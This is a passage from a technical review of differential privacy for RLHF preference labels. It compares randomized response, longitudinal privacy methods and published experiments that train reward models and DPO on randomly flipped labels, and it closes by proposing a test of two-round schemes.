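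$$\frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}.$$

A larger m has two opposing effects here. It adds labels, which shrinks the square root. It also pushes p towards one half, and for small ε/m the factor 2p − 1 is approximately ε/(2m). Substituting this gives

$$\frac{2m}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}} = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{dm}{n}}.$$

The bound therefore grows with the square root of m. If every rater makes twice as many judgements, the bound on the error rises by 41%, whereas without privacy it would fall by 29%. In their final version, Zhang and colleagues allow for less favourable coverage, which replaces √d with d but leaves the dependence on m unchanged.

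The effective number of labels, (2p − 1)² times the actual number, shows that the loss is real, which a growing upper bound on the error can't prove by itself. Zhang and colleagues' summarization experiment has 1,800 users with 50 labels each, or 90,000 in all. The table shows how many unflipped labels those 90,000 would equal at a rater-level ε of 3 if the company divided them differently among raters. The last column keeps the number of raters at 1,800 instead of keeping the total at 90,000.

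| Labels per rater | Raters needed for 90,000 labels | Keep probability | Effective labels out of 90,000 | Effective labels from 1,800 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,800 | 51.5% | 81 | 81 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 57.4% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 64.6% | 7,600 | 760 |
| 2 | 45,000 | 81.8% | 36,000 | 1,450 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 95.3% | 74,000 | 1,480 |

These figures are for items that divide raters evenly, and they would be lower for items on which most raters agree. They also assume a single round of flipping. Under the two-round scheme, ε/m must cover the long-run limit, so it fixes p₁. An instantaneous round at 0.75 then cuts the value of a single report by another factor of four, which reduces the 81 effective labels to about 20.

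According to the last column, a company with 1,800 raters would learn 18 times as much from one label per rater as from 50. If it has already paid for 50 from each rater, it should discard all but one. The rater's device can make the selection by choosing one item at random, without regard to the answer, and reporting only that label at the full ε of 3.

When the number of raters is fixed, information is greatest at about 2.2 units of ε per label, so the best number of labels per rater is one or two at a rater-level ε of 3 and about four at an ε of 8. Four labels at ε = 8 carry as much information as 2.3 unflipped ones, so even with this much weaker privacy, 1,800 raters would supply only about 4,200 effective labels.

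Rater-level privacy doesn't require the error to grow with m. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error of any method satisfying their definition is at least of the order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt m\,n\,\varepsilon},$$

and both terms shrink as raters contribute more. The growth comes from flipping each label separately. Their own algorithm, AUP-RLHF, comes closer to this lower bound by averaging over each rater's labels before it adds noise, but it runs during training, so a trusted party has to hold the true labels.

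### Allowing a small chance of failure

The ε/m rule guards against a privacy loss of the full ε, which occurs only in the extremely unlikely event that all 50 reports are evidence for the same one of the two opposite raters. When each label has a 48.5% chance of being flipped, roughly half the reports are evidence for each rater, and most of their effects cancel. The total privacy loss behaves like a random walk, so its typical size grows with √m instead of m.

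A standard result called advanced composition takes advantage of this. If the limit may fail with a small probability δ, each label can have a privacy loss of roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2m\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

This exceeds ε/m only when m is greater than 2 ln(1/δ). At δ = 10⁻⁵, m must be at least 24 labels per rater. The table shows both rules for 90,000 labels at a rater-level ε of 3.

| Labels per rater | Raters | ε per label, δ = 0 | ε per label, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Effective labels, δ = 0 | Effective labels, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
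|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,800 | 0.06 | 0.088 | 81 | 176 |
| 200 | 450 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 5 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 9 |

At 50 labels per rater, each label's ε rises by less than half. At 1,000 labels per rater, it rises more than sixfold, and the effective number of labels increases by a factor of 43, but only from 0.2 to 9, which is still useless for training.

With this gain, extra labels from a rater no longer damage the reward model, but they don't improve it either. Under the approximation, a rater's m labels together are worth $\varepsilon^2/(8\ln(1/\delta))$ unflipped labels, regardless of m. At these settings, every rater contributes about 0.1 of an effective label, whether they judge 50 items or 1,000. A rater who gives one label at ε = 3, with no chance of failure, contributes 0.82.

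The gain at 50 labels depends on the version of the theorem. The approximation leaves out a smaller term, so it slightly overstates the gain. But the underlying theorem covers every kind of randomizer and is loose for randomized response. Counting the possible outcomes of 50 flips exactly gives about 0.10 per label, or some 240 effective labels, three times as many as ε/m gives. Zhang and colleagues quote a stricter version, stated for ε below 1, in the proof for their training algorithm. Applied here, it would give only 0.043, worse than ε/m.

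The AUP-RLHF paper doesn't apply any version of advanced composition to randomized response. Its comparison holds randomized response to δ = 0 but allows AUP-RLHF a δ of 10⁻⁵. That puts randomized response at a disadvantage, but even tripling its 81 effective labels would leave too few.

### Many raters doing little each

The calculations support a hard cap on how many labels one person gives. A cap would also help if there were no privacy noise. Zhang and colleagues assume that all raters share one reward function, so the fiftieth label from a rater is as informative as the first. In the immigration example this is false, because one person's labels largely repeat the same view. If the company wants to know how raters as a whole lean, 50 true labels from one person are about as informative as 2.7 labels from different people.

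A chatbot's own users are the largest supply of such people. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, and presumes that the answers are used to train a reward model. A company could ask each user only once, but the prompt would usually come from the user's own conversation, and label privacy doesn't hide the prompt. To collect one label per person on public prompts, the company would have to show users items unrelated to what they were doing, and many would probably skip them.

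Paid platforms can also spread the work across more raters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) recruited annotators through Prolific, which connects researchers with paid participants. Each annotator read the guidelines, worked through one practice example and judged six items per assignment. At a rater-level ε of 3, 90,000 labels would be worth about 5,400 if each person gave six, compared with 81 if each gave 50. The higher figure holds only if nobody takes a second assignment, so the cap has to apply to each person across all assignments, accounts and vendors.

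Small workloads also raise the cost of each label. If every rater needs a practice example, a rater who labels six items makes seven judgements, while one who labels a single item makes two. The company also has to recruit, instruct and pay 90,000 people instead of 1,800. For items that call for a doctor or a tax lawyer, 90,000 suitable raters may not exist.

Quality control suffers even more. *PrivacyAlign* manually reviewed annotators whose work attracted many flags, and removed those confirmed as poor, along with all their annotations. With one round at 0.75, it takes about 50 questions with known answers to tell a careful rater from a guesser. A rater who gives five noisy labels provides too few, and each extra question would use up part of their ε. The company could instead test raters on harmless practice items, without noise, before the private work, though a rater who passes may later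 stop paying attention.

Relaxing the cap by renewing it each month would protect the labels a rater gives in any one month, but political views usually last much longer. A rater who gave one label a month at ln 3 for 50 months would be as exposed as one who gave all 50 in an afternoon. Capping only the items that look political is also risky, because conversations about other things also reveal a lot about people's politics.

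Even with a cap, the choice of ε matters, because two designs with the same rater-level ε can expose raters to very different degrees in practice. At ε = 3, the majority attack on 50 very noisy labels identifies the rater's immigration view only 55% of the time. A single label at the same ε identifies it 77% of the time, and the report reveals the label itself with 95% confidence. Both designs meet the same worst-case limit, but the second comes much closer to it. A company that collects one label per person can lower ε to ln 3, which reduces the attack's accuracy to 65%, and still get the equivalent of 22,500 unflipped labels from 90,000 raters.

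## Longitudinal methods designed for changing answers

RAPPOR protects a changing value less well than a fixed one, because the device stores a separate noisy answer for every value that comes up. Researchers have since designed methods for changing values, mostly for software statistics. Some store fewer answers, and others draw on the privacy budget only when something changes.

### Storing fewer answers

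*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes dBitFlipPM, a Microsoft method suited to numbers that vary slightly from day to day, such as time spent in an app. The method divides the range into buckets, so that 61 and 64 minutes usually count as the same value. Each device picks d buckets at random. For every bucket its value could fall into, the device generates d noisy bits, each indicating whether the value is in one of the picked buckets, and stores them permanently. At each collection, it sends the bits stored for its current bucket without adding more noise.

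A changed report therefore proves that the value changed, so the guarantee only compares people whose values change on the same days. For example, it can compare someone who uses an app for 30 minutes on weekdays and two hours at weekends with someone who uses it for four hours on weekdays and ten minutes at weekends. If two such people each have w distinct values, their reports can shift the odds between them by a factor of at most $e^{w\varepsilon}$. In 31 days of records from 3 million users, more than 2 million had a single rounded value for each of two apps, but 1–5% of users shared their pattern of changes with at most one other person. Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, object that such a guarantee depends on how other people behave and may not protect someone with unusual habits at all.

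To obscure when an answer changed, Ding and colleagues suggest flipping the stored bits again at each report, which restores RAPPOR's second round. Microsoft used their methods to collect app statistics from millions of Windows 10 devices.

A preference label has only two values, so there are no intermediate values to group. Applied to one item, dBitFlipPM becomes the design that stores one noisy answer for each item and true answer, but without the instantaneous round. If the two stored answers differ, the company sees every change of mind immediately.

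L-GRR and L-OSUE, both from Arcolezi and colleagues, keep two rounds and are designed for better accuracy. In each round, L-GRR keeps the current option with a fixed probability and otherwise picks another at random. With two options, it is exactly the two-round scheme for preference labels. L-OSUE gives every option its own bit. In the first round, the true option's bit stays on only half the time, but the other bits rarely switch on, which helps with long lists, where nearly all the bits start off. By the paper's approximate formulas for one round, this encoding has four times the variance of randomized response when there are two options, and at ε = ln 3 it has lower variance only above 11 options. A labelling company that already uses the two-round scheme for preference labels would therefore gain nothing by switching to either method.

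Neither variant reduces the privacy loss from changing values. With k possible values, the limit on that loss is kε∞, as in RAPPOR. LOLOHA (longitudinal local hashing) lowers the limit by storing answers for a few hash cells rather than for every value. In the version that Arcolezi and Palamidessi describe, collection works as follows.

1. The device picks a random hash function, which assigns every possible value to one of g cells, and tells the server which function it picked.
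2. At each collection, the device looks up the cell of its current value.
3. If that cell has not come up before, the device draws a noisy version of it. It keeps the true cell with probability $e^{\varepsilon_\infty}/(e^{\varepsilon_\infty}+g-1)$ and otherwise picks another at random. It stores the result for that cell.
4. The device adds fresh noise to the stored result and sends it.

To estimate how common a value is, the server counts the people whose report matches the cell their hash function assigns to that value. Suppose there are two cells and each round keeps the answer with probability 0.75. Someone with the value matches with probability 0.625. Someone with a different value matches with probability 0.5, because a random hash function puts two values in the same cell with probability 0.5. If 10% of people have the value, 51.25% of reports will match. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing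 by 0.125 recovers the 10%.

A device with g cells stores at most g answers, so the limit is gε∞. For 1,000 possible homepages at ε∞ = ln 3, the limit is 2.2 with two cells, compared with about 1,100 for a method that stores an answer for each homepage. Like RAPPOR's limit, this one doesn't cover the timing of changes.

In experiments where people's values kept changing, Arcolezi and Palamidessi found LOLOHA about as accurate as the existing two-round methods, with a privacy loss 15 to 25 times lower. (They write "orders of magnitude", but their formulas show that these are plain multiples.) For dBitFlipPM, the limit on privacy loss is $\min(d+1, b)\,\varepsilon_\infty$, where b is the number of buckets and d is the number each device reports on. This matches the limit for two-cell LOLOHA when d = 1, but accuracy is then lower. Ding and colleagues' error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{b/d}$,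 so with 32 buckets it is 5.7 times as large at d = 1 as at d = 32. When devices reported on every bucket, an observer could detect 100% of the changes.

### Paying only for changes

Joseph and colleagues' alternative, THRESH, protects a person's entire history with an ordinary ε guarantee, whatever other people do. The server publishes an estimate, such as the share of people who use a feature, and divides time into epochs. After each epoch, every device compares its recent data with its data from the last update and casts a noisy vote on whether the estimate is out of date. If enough devices vote for an update, every device sends a noisy average and the server recalculates the estimate.

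Devices whose data has changed a lot vote in every epoch, while the others vote only occasionally, so that a small drift in the population doesn't use up everyone's ε. Each device also caps how many truthful votes and averages it sends. Once it reaches the cap, it sends random messages unrelated to its data. If the population changes too often, the estimates become inaccurate but the privacy guarantee still holds.

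In the simplest case, where everyone's data follows the same distribution, THRESH needs that distribution to change fewer than about $\varepsilon\alpha\sqrt{n}$ times to keep the error to at most α with n people, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each person also needs about 1/α² observations per epoch. With 1,800 raters, a rater-level ε of 3 and an error of 5 percentage points, THRESH could follow about six changes, and each rater would have to judge 400 items per epoch.

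Other methods send differences between successive values. DDRM, which Arcolezi and Palamidessi discuss, does this and relies on most people's values rarely changing. *Randomize the Future* (2021) shows how a device can hide when a value changes. A yes-or-no value can change by −1, 0 or +1 between collections, and the device reports at most k changes. Before collection starts, it draws k random signs, each slightly more likely to be plus than minus. It multiplies the first change by the first sign, the second change by the second sign, and so on, and sends each result. When nothing has changed, it sends +1 or −1 at random. The server therefore receives +1 or −1 every time, and the reports sent when nothing changed cancel out across many people.

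Preference labels don't fit this pattern. If raters choose the first and second response about equally often, successive labels differ about half the time, so there are few unchanged values to exploit. A label on a new item also doesn't update the previous label.

The way the device draws the signs is more relevant. It draws all k together and replaces combinations that would reveal too much. This allows a privacy loss of $\varepsilon/(5\sqrt{k})$ per sign instead of $\varepsilon/k$, with no chance that the privacy guarantee fails. A device could randomize one rater's k labels in the same way, which would add less noise than flipping each label separately if k were above 25. But at a rater-level ε of 1, all k labels together would be worth at most about 0.01 unflipped labels, however large k is, while a single label at ε = 1 is worth 0.21. Each rater's labels would therefore still need a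 cap.

### Releasing an answer gradually

For a rater who judges new items, dividing the total ε among the reports, as Erlingsson and colleagues suggest, works worse than using it all on one label and then stopping. With a total ε of 3, that one label is worth 0.82 unflipped labels. If the device instead uses half of the remaining ε on each label, all the labels the rater ever gives are together worth about 0.58 unflipped labels.

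Releasing the privacy budget gradually is more useful when the company wants a more accurate report of a label it already has. *Randomized Response with Gradual Release of Privacy Budget* (2024) replaces RAPPOR's repeated noisy reports with a permanent answer that becomes more accurate in steps. Each new release has the same distribution as a single randomized response at the new ε, and the earlier releases add no information about the label beyond what the newest one reveals.

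For example, the device could first report a preference label with a keep probability of 0.625 and later raise this to 0.75. If the first report was true, the device repeats it with probability 0.9. If the first report was false, the device corrects it with probability 0.5. The second report is then true with probability

$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

The company should train on the second report alone, because the first adds no information. The device can delete the true answer without waiting for the second report if it draws the 0.75 version first, then flips that version with probability 0.25 to make the noisier one.

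Gradual release suits a company that doesn't know in advance how much accuracy it needs. At the privacy loss of three two-round reports, the company needs 4.6 times as many labels as it would without noise, the same as if it had chosen that ε from the start. With the three reports themselves, it would need 8 times as many. Gradual release still assumes that the true answer stays the same, so it improves on repeated reports of one click but doesn't help with a second click.

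### Why frequencies can't train a reward model

Except for gradual release, these methods estimate how common a value is in a population, but a reward model has to learn which response won on each item. If a database error swapped the labels of the refugee item and an item about cooking, the overall share of wins for the first response would stay the same, but the reward model would learn the wrong preference from both.

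| Method | What the device stores | What the guarantee covers | Usable label for each item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-GRR and L-OSUE | One noisy answer per value | Values, up to kε∞, but not the timing of changes | Yes, if each item has its own stored answers |
| dBitFlipPM | d noisy bits per bucket | People whose values change on the same days | Yes, but it becomes an ordinary stored flip |
| LOLOHA | One noisy answer per cell | Values, up to gε∞, but not the timing of changes | With two cells, for about half of the items |
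| THRESH | Recent data and a count of truthful messages | The whole history | No |
| *Randomize the Future* | Signs drawn in advance | Histories with at most k changes | No |

A company could apply LOLOHA to preference labels by treating each combination of an item and its winning response as a value, and hashing all of them into two cells. The limit on total privacy loss would stay the same as the number of possible values grew. But for any given item, "A won" and "B won" land in the same cell with probability 1/2, and the report then doesn't depend on which response the rater chose. About half of the items therefore give the company no information. If each round of randomized response keeps its input with probability 0.75, the company needs 32 times as many labels as it would without noise, instead of 16.

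The useful half has a worse problem because the device stores only two noisy answers, one for each cell, and reuses them for every item. If 1,800 raters judge 50 items each, their 90,000 labels depend on only 3,600 permanent flips. More labels from the same raters can't average out those flips, and an item with an obvious answer can expose the rater's answers to many others, as happens when a device stores one noisy answer for every "first".

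Increasing the number of cells to ten reduces the share of uninformative items to about 10%. However, at ε∞ = ln 3, the device keeps the true cell only 25% of the time in the first round, and the limit rises to about 11.

Most recent work still estimates population statistics. *MTSP-LDP* (2025) proposes a framework for publishing stream data for several tasks at once. In *PLDP-IDS* (2026), each person chooses an ε and the number of consecutive time slots it covers, and the server estimates how common each value is in every slot. For raters, a privacy limit that covers only a window of time slots has the same weakness as a cap that renews every month.

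*Masking Intent, Sustaining Equilibrium* (2026) is closer to preference labelling. It covers mobile crowdsensing, where a platform recruits people to collect data with their phones. Each person has a list of yes-or-no intentions, and the device randomizes every entry separately, stores the result and resends it for the rest of the epoch. This method is essentially one stored flip per item, and it gives the platform a usable answer for each entry. The guarantee covers a change to one entry, much like item-level privacy.

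### Estimating which model wins

Population methods do suit one common use of preference labels, measuring how often raters prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. The company needs only the overall win rate, so the device can summarize a rater's labels before it adds noise.

In Ding and colleagues' method for estimating averages, a rater's device combines the labels into a share and sends one random bit based on it. Suppose a rater preferred the new model in 30 of 50 comparisons, a share of 0.6. At ε = ln 3, the device sends a 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55 and otherwise sends a 0. To estimate the average share across raters, the company subtracts 0.25 from the share of 1s it receives and doubles the result. Because the device sends only that bit, the ln 3 limit covers all 50 labels together.

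With 1,800 raters, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.4 percentage points. If the devices instead flipped each of the 50 labels separately under the same rater-level limit, the standard error would be about 15 points, too large to tell a clearly better model from a worse one.

The company may want a new estimate every month. Ding and colleagues handle small changes by rounding each number up or down at a random threshold, which the device picks once. The device then stores one noisy bit for "up" and one for "down". If a rater's share moves from 0.60 to 0.62, it has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, so the device almost always sends the same bit again. The rounding doesn't weaken the accuracy guarantee, because different devices have different thresholds. It also solves Erlingsson and colleagues' problem of collecting someone's age in days, since the rounded age changes only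 once, on a day determined by the random threshold.

Correlated noise could make a win rate more precise. Zheng (2025), in *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response*, puts people in pairs and has each pair randomize its answers jointly, while hiding who is paired with whom. At the same level of privacy, this made frequency estimates more accurate in most of the cases tested, by up to two orders of magnitude. The gain is in the aggregate estimate, so individual labels are no more reliable.

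Letting raters choose their own level of privacy could bias the result. *PLDP-IDS* notes that people with more sensitive data tend to choose stronger protection. If raters with unpopular political views choose stronger protection and therefore report less often, the win rate will mostly reflect other raters' preferences unless the company corrects for it.

Summarizing before adding noise even works for training a very simple reward model. In the linear model described earlier, where x is the difference between two responses' features, the ordinary loss depends on the labels y (coded as +1 and −1) only through the sum of yx over all items, so the company doesn't need the individual labels if it can estimate that sum.

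Suppose the model has ten features, such as length and politeness, with differences between −1 and 1. Each device could pick one feature at random, average yx for that feature over all the rater's items, and send one noisy bit about the average. Arcolezi and colleagues prove that sampling one attribute per person gives a smaller error than splitting ε among all of them. At a rater-level ε of ln 3, the standard error for each feature's average is about 0.15 with 1,800 raters and 0.02 with 90,000. This would be precise enough to detect strong preferences about a few features, but the error grows with the number of features. The method also requires the features to stay fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole neural network. That training changes the features and requires the label for each item.

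## Language models trained on randomly flipped labels

Several research groups have trained language models on preference labels after applying randomized response to each label separately. They took labels from public datasets, treated them as true and flipped some of them in software rather than on raters' devices. Where the flips happen does not affect what a model learns, so these experiments are a fair test of training, but not of how raters would behave.

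The table shows how many labels randomized response changes at different values of ε. The four-option column applies to survey questions, and the last column to pairwise items that split raters evenly.

| ε | Preference labels flipped | Four-option answers changed | Unflipped labels that 1,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 73% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 65% | 60 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 52% | 214 |
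| 2 | 11.9% | 29% | 580 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2% | 973 |
| 9 | 0.01% | 0.04% | over 999 |

The size of the dataset matters as much as ε. At ε = 0.5, 161,000 randomly flipped labels are about as useful as 9,700 unflipped ones, while 750 are only as useful as 45.

### Training with and without a correction

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest experiments, training models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with DPO, which learns directly from the labels. Their datasets were Anthropic's HH-RLHF (161,000 comparisons of chatbot replies), OpenAI's summary comparisons (92,000) and UltraFeedback (64,000 comparisons). They randomized each label once, made one pass through the data and used the ordinary DPO loss, with no correction for the flips.

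They compared this with PrivDPO, their own method, which adds the noise during training. On a single pass, however, PrivDPO makes the same updates as DPO with flipped labels and the debiased loss, so the comparison also tests the correction. For a true label, the size of a DPO update is proportional to ψ, the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong response. With probability p, both methods replace ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1). Otherwise, they replace it with ψ − e^ε/(e^ε − 1).

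The table shows how often the trained models ranked the preferred response higher on HH-RLHF test pairs.

| Model | ε = 0.5, ordinary loss | ε = 0.5, corrected | ε = 1, ordinary loss | ε = 1, corrected | No flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

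The correction had a much larger effect on the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. At ε = 0.5, it made the margin 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 times as large for the three models. In theory, ordinary training multiplies small reward differences by about 2p − 1 = 0.245, so the correction should make them about 1/0.245 ≈ 4.1 times as large, which is close to the measured increases. The correction mostly restores the scale of the scores and improves their order only a little.

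GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the corrected models' responses to the uncorrected models' in 55.5% to 78.9% of comparisons at ε = 0.5, depending on the model and dataset. Some of this lead may come from reward scale alone, since every run had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. For the largest model (32 billion parameters), the correction also raised ranking accuracy from 55.5% to 65.2%. Most of these results come from a single run each.

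Other work applies the same correction to ordinary annotation mistakes. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), the debiased loss beat the standard one on noisy preferences, including with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20% of labels. Privacy noise is usually heavier. A 20% flip rate corresponds to an ε of about 1.4, and two rounds that each keep a label with probability 0.75 flip 37.5% of labels overall.

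### A reward model trained on flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model, as a company using two-round randomized response would. They applied random flipping once to each label in 38,821 pairs from HH-RLHF. The reward model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an added layer that outputs a score between −5 and 5. They first trained only that layer, then the whole network for five passes, using a likelihood that accounts for the flips. Finally, they trained a language model against the reward model with PPO.

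| Training | Labels flipped | Equivalent unflipped labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 53.8% |
| Reward model at ε = 0.1 | 47.5% | 97 | 53.0% |
| Reward model at ε = 0.5 | 37.8% | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Reward model at ε = 2 | 11.9% | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| DPO without flips | 0% | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the labels had no visible benefit, which is unsurprising because they are worth fewer than 100 unflipped ones. At ε = 0.5, the gain over supervised fine-tuning was 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance even if the evaluation used all 2,313 held-out pairs.

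Wu and colleagues suggest that their deliberately cautious reward estimates and the flips both contributed to the gap between 60.7% and 70.4%. The flips probably explain little of it, since the labels at ε = 2 are equivalent to about 22,500 unflipped ones. The experiment did not include a run with unflipped labels and the same reward model and PPO settings, which would separate the effect of privacy from that of the training method.

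### Adding a model's own guesses

A company can also ask a partly trained model which response is better. Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, combine such guesses with flipped labels in two stages:

1. They flip every label once and divide the dataset in half.
2. They train a language model on the first half with the ordinary DPO loss.
3. The trained model picks the better response in each pair from the second half.
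4. They combine each pick with the flipped label for that pair and continue training the model on the combined labels.

The privacy loss for each label stays at ε, because the true labels play no part after step 1.

To combine the two sources, Teku and colleagues weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. For a flipped label, this weight is simply ε. A model with error rate γ has a weight of ln((1 − γ)/γ), which is 0.41 if it is wrong 40% of the time. When the sources disagree, the one with the larger weight wins. The researchers estimate γ without true labels by counting how often the model disagrees with the flipped labels. If f is the flip rate and μ the rate of disagreement, then

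$$\gamma = \frac{\mu - f}{1-2f}.$$

With only two sources, this rule uses whichever makes fewer errors overall instead of blending them, as Teku and colleagues show in an appendix. If the model makes fewer errors, it trains on its own guesses instead of the second half's labels. Otherwise, it trains only on the flipped labels, as usual.

The first-stage model's error rates suggest that its guesses rarely affect the result. It was wrong on 41.3% of pairs at ε = 0.1, 40.2% at 0.5, 36.6% at 1 and 36.2% at 2. Randomized response has a higher error rate than the model only at ε = 0.1, where the estimate of γ is also very unreliable. With 1,000 pairs in the second half, the estimate's standard error would be about 32 percentage points.

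Teku and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, truthy-dpo and HH-RLHF, using Pythia-1B and two sizes of GPT-2 (774 and 355 million parameters). GPT-4 scored responses to about 100 test prompts, and the table gives the percentage on which PROPS won or tied. The comparison with DP-SGD, a central method that adds noise to the training gradients, covers only the two GPT-2 models.

| ε | Against plain randomized response, AlpacaEval (Pythia / GPT-2 Large / Medium) | Against plain randomized response, truthy-dpo (same order) | Against DP-SGD, HH-RLHF (Large / Medium) | Against DP-SGD, truthy-dpo (Large / Medium) |
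|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 / 47 / 55 | 66 / 62 / 72 | 55 / 60 | 68 / 81 |
| 0.5 | 65 / 76 / 86 | 56 / 71 / 61 | 62 / 60 | 67 / 59 |
| 1 | 59 / 71 / 84 | 63 / 52 / 46 | 66 / 63 | 61 / 51 |
| 2 | 51 / 38 / 75 | 62 / 58 / 55 | 64 / 45 | 47 / 61 |

Ties count as wins for PROPS, which raises its score. In a separate comparison of two and three stages, 9% to 18% of prompts were ties. At that rate, PROPS would score about 55% to 59% against an equally good method, so many of its results show little or no advantage. Three stages did worse than two at ε = 0.5 and 1, and slightly better at ε = 2.

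The strongest results against plain randomized response, 86% and 84%, are at ε = 0.5 and 1, where the rule would normally follow the flipped labels. These results may therefore come from the training schedule, which differs between the methods, though the error rates could also differ between models and datasets. At ε = 0.1, the roughly 750 training labels from truthy-dpo carry about as much information as two unflipped labels. Any advantage at this ε probably comes from what the model already knew, which training on its own guesses could reinforce.

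DP-SGD also protects the prompts and responses, so it has to hide more at the same ε. The comparison shows what a company can gain by protecting only labels, but not that PROPS is the best way to protect them.

Jiang and colleagues object that PROPS uses part of its data, 15% on truthy-dpo, for supervised fine-tuning without privacy. A model trained to imitate preferred responses can reveal which response the rater chose, and flipping the labels later can't undo this. Wu and colleagues may have the same problem on a larger scale. Their fine-tuning set contains preferred responses and has the same number of training examples, 38,821, as their set of preference pairs. If both sets come from the same conversations, the language model learned from every true label before private training began. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning equally on both responses in each pair.

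### Survey answers from whole groups

The study by Qi and colleagues uses answers closer to the beliefs raters might want to hide. The attack described earlier, which traced World Values Survey records to their regions, motivated the study.

For their main experiment, Qi and colleagues had a language model reword each of 94 survey questions 20 times, which gave 1,500 training examples and 380 test examples. All versions of a question were in the same set. Each label was the median answer of a group of respondents. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B to predict this label, using an ordinary loss without correction.

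The study compared three ways of adding noise. Randomized response randomly changed the group's median answer. The exponential mechanism drew an answer at random, favouring those that more respondents had given. DP-SGD left the labels unchanged and added noise during training. Randomized response had the lowest error at most values of ε.

The best result for randomized response is less impressive as evidence about privacy. With Qwen, the average error was 0.089 of the answer scale at ε = 16, compared with 0.092 without noise. At ε = 16, the chance that randomized response changes even one of the 1,500 labels is about 1 in 2,000, so the two runs almost certainly had identical data. The flips stop providing useful protection once ε exceeds about 9. The best errors for the other methods were 0.129 at ε = 32 for the exponential mechanism and 0.145 at ε = 513 for DP-SGD. The exponential mechanism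 was also at a disadvantage because, with little noise, it picks the most common answer, which worked worse than the median in these tests.

A second test, on opinion data from different countries, is more informative about smaller values of ε. Similarity to people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without noise. Training with randomized response raised it to 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5.

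Qi and colleagues apply ε to the label of one training record, but their main experiment has 20 rewordings of every question. Their description implies that they randomize each record's label independently. If so, the 20 records act as repeated reports of one group answer, with a combined privacy loss of up to 20ε. At ε = 1, randomized response keeps a four-option answer 48% of the time, so the true answer would appear about 9.5 times in 20 and each false one about 3.5 times. A model can learn the true answer from those counts, which may partly explain why randomized response did so well. Storing one noisy answer per question and copying it to every rewording would keep the loss at ε.

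In the researchers' worst case, a respondent who contributes n records has a privacy loss of nε. A person whose answers contributed to all 75 training questions could therefore have a loss of 75 at ε = 1, even without counting the rewordings. The researchers leave respondent-level protection to future work.

### The missing two-round experiment

All four studies add randomness to each training record only once. They differ in what ε covers and in whether training corrects for the noise.

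| Study | What ε covers | Correction for flips | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One preference label | Only in PrivDPO | 38% at ε = 0.5, 27% at ε = 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | One preference label | Yes, in the likelihood | 47.5% at ε = 0.1, 12% at ε = 2 |
| Teku and colleagues | One preference label | No | 47.5% at ε = 0.1, 12% at ε = 2 |
| Qi and colleagues | One record's group answer | No | Practically none at the best result, ε = 16 |

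Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a reward model was trained on labels that went through both a permanent and an instantaneous round. This gap hardly matters if the company requests only one report of each label. Two rounds that each keep the label with probability 0.75 are then equivalent to one round at ε = 0.51, so the existing results at ε = 0.5 show roughly what to expect.

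Training on several reports that share one stored answer remains untested. A small experiment could use the 38,821 training pairs and 2,313 test pairs from Wu and colleagues' study. The first model could be a linear reward model on fixed features, which takes little compute to train. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), such a model ranked 66% of HH-RLHF test pairs correctly, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2.

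The researchers would train the model with the debiased loss on each version of the labels in the table below. They would also train it on random subsets of the true labels, with the sizes in the last column. Theory predicts that training on each noisy version will produce a model about as accurate as training on its matching subset, at least for evenly divided items.

| Labels | Privacy loss per label | Matching number of true labels |
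|---|---|---|
| One stored flip at 0.75 | 1.10 | 9,700 |
| Two rounds at 0.75, one report | 0.51 | 2,400 |
| Two rounds at 0.75, five reports | 1.09 | 6,100 |
| Two rounds at 0.75, 50 reports | 1.10 | 9,200 |

Accuracy on 2,313 test pairs has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but every version would be tested on the same pairs, so much of that error cancels when they are compared. Repeating each run 20 times with new flips would reduce the remaining noise. The researchers could then fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model on the same labels to check whether a large network memorizes wrong stored answers that appear in several reports, which the linear model can't show.

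Testing what happens when people change their answers would require human raters. A few dozen could judge 100 items twice, several days apart, with no noise added to their answers. Researchers could then apply each rule for storing answers to this data repeatedly, and measure the reward model's accuracy and how much an attacker learns about each rater.

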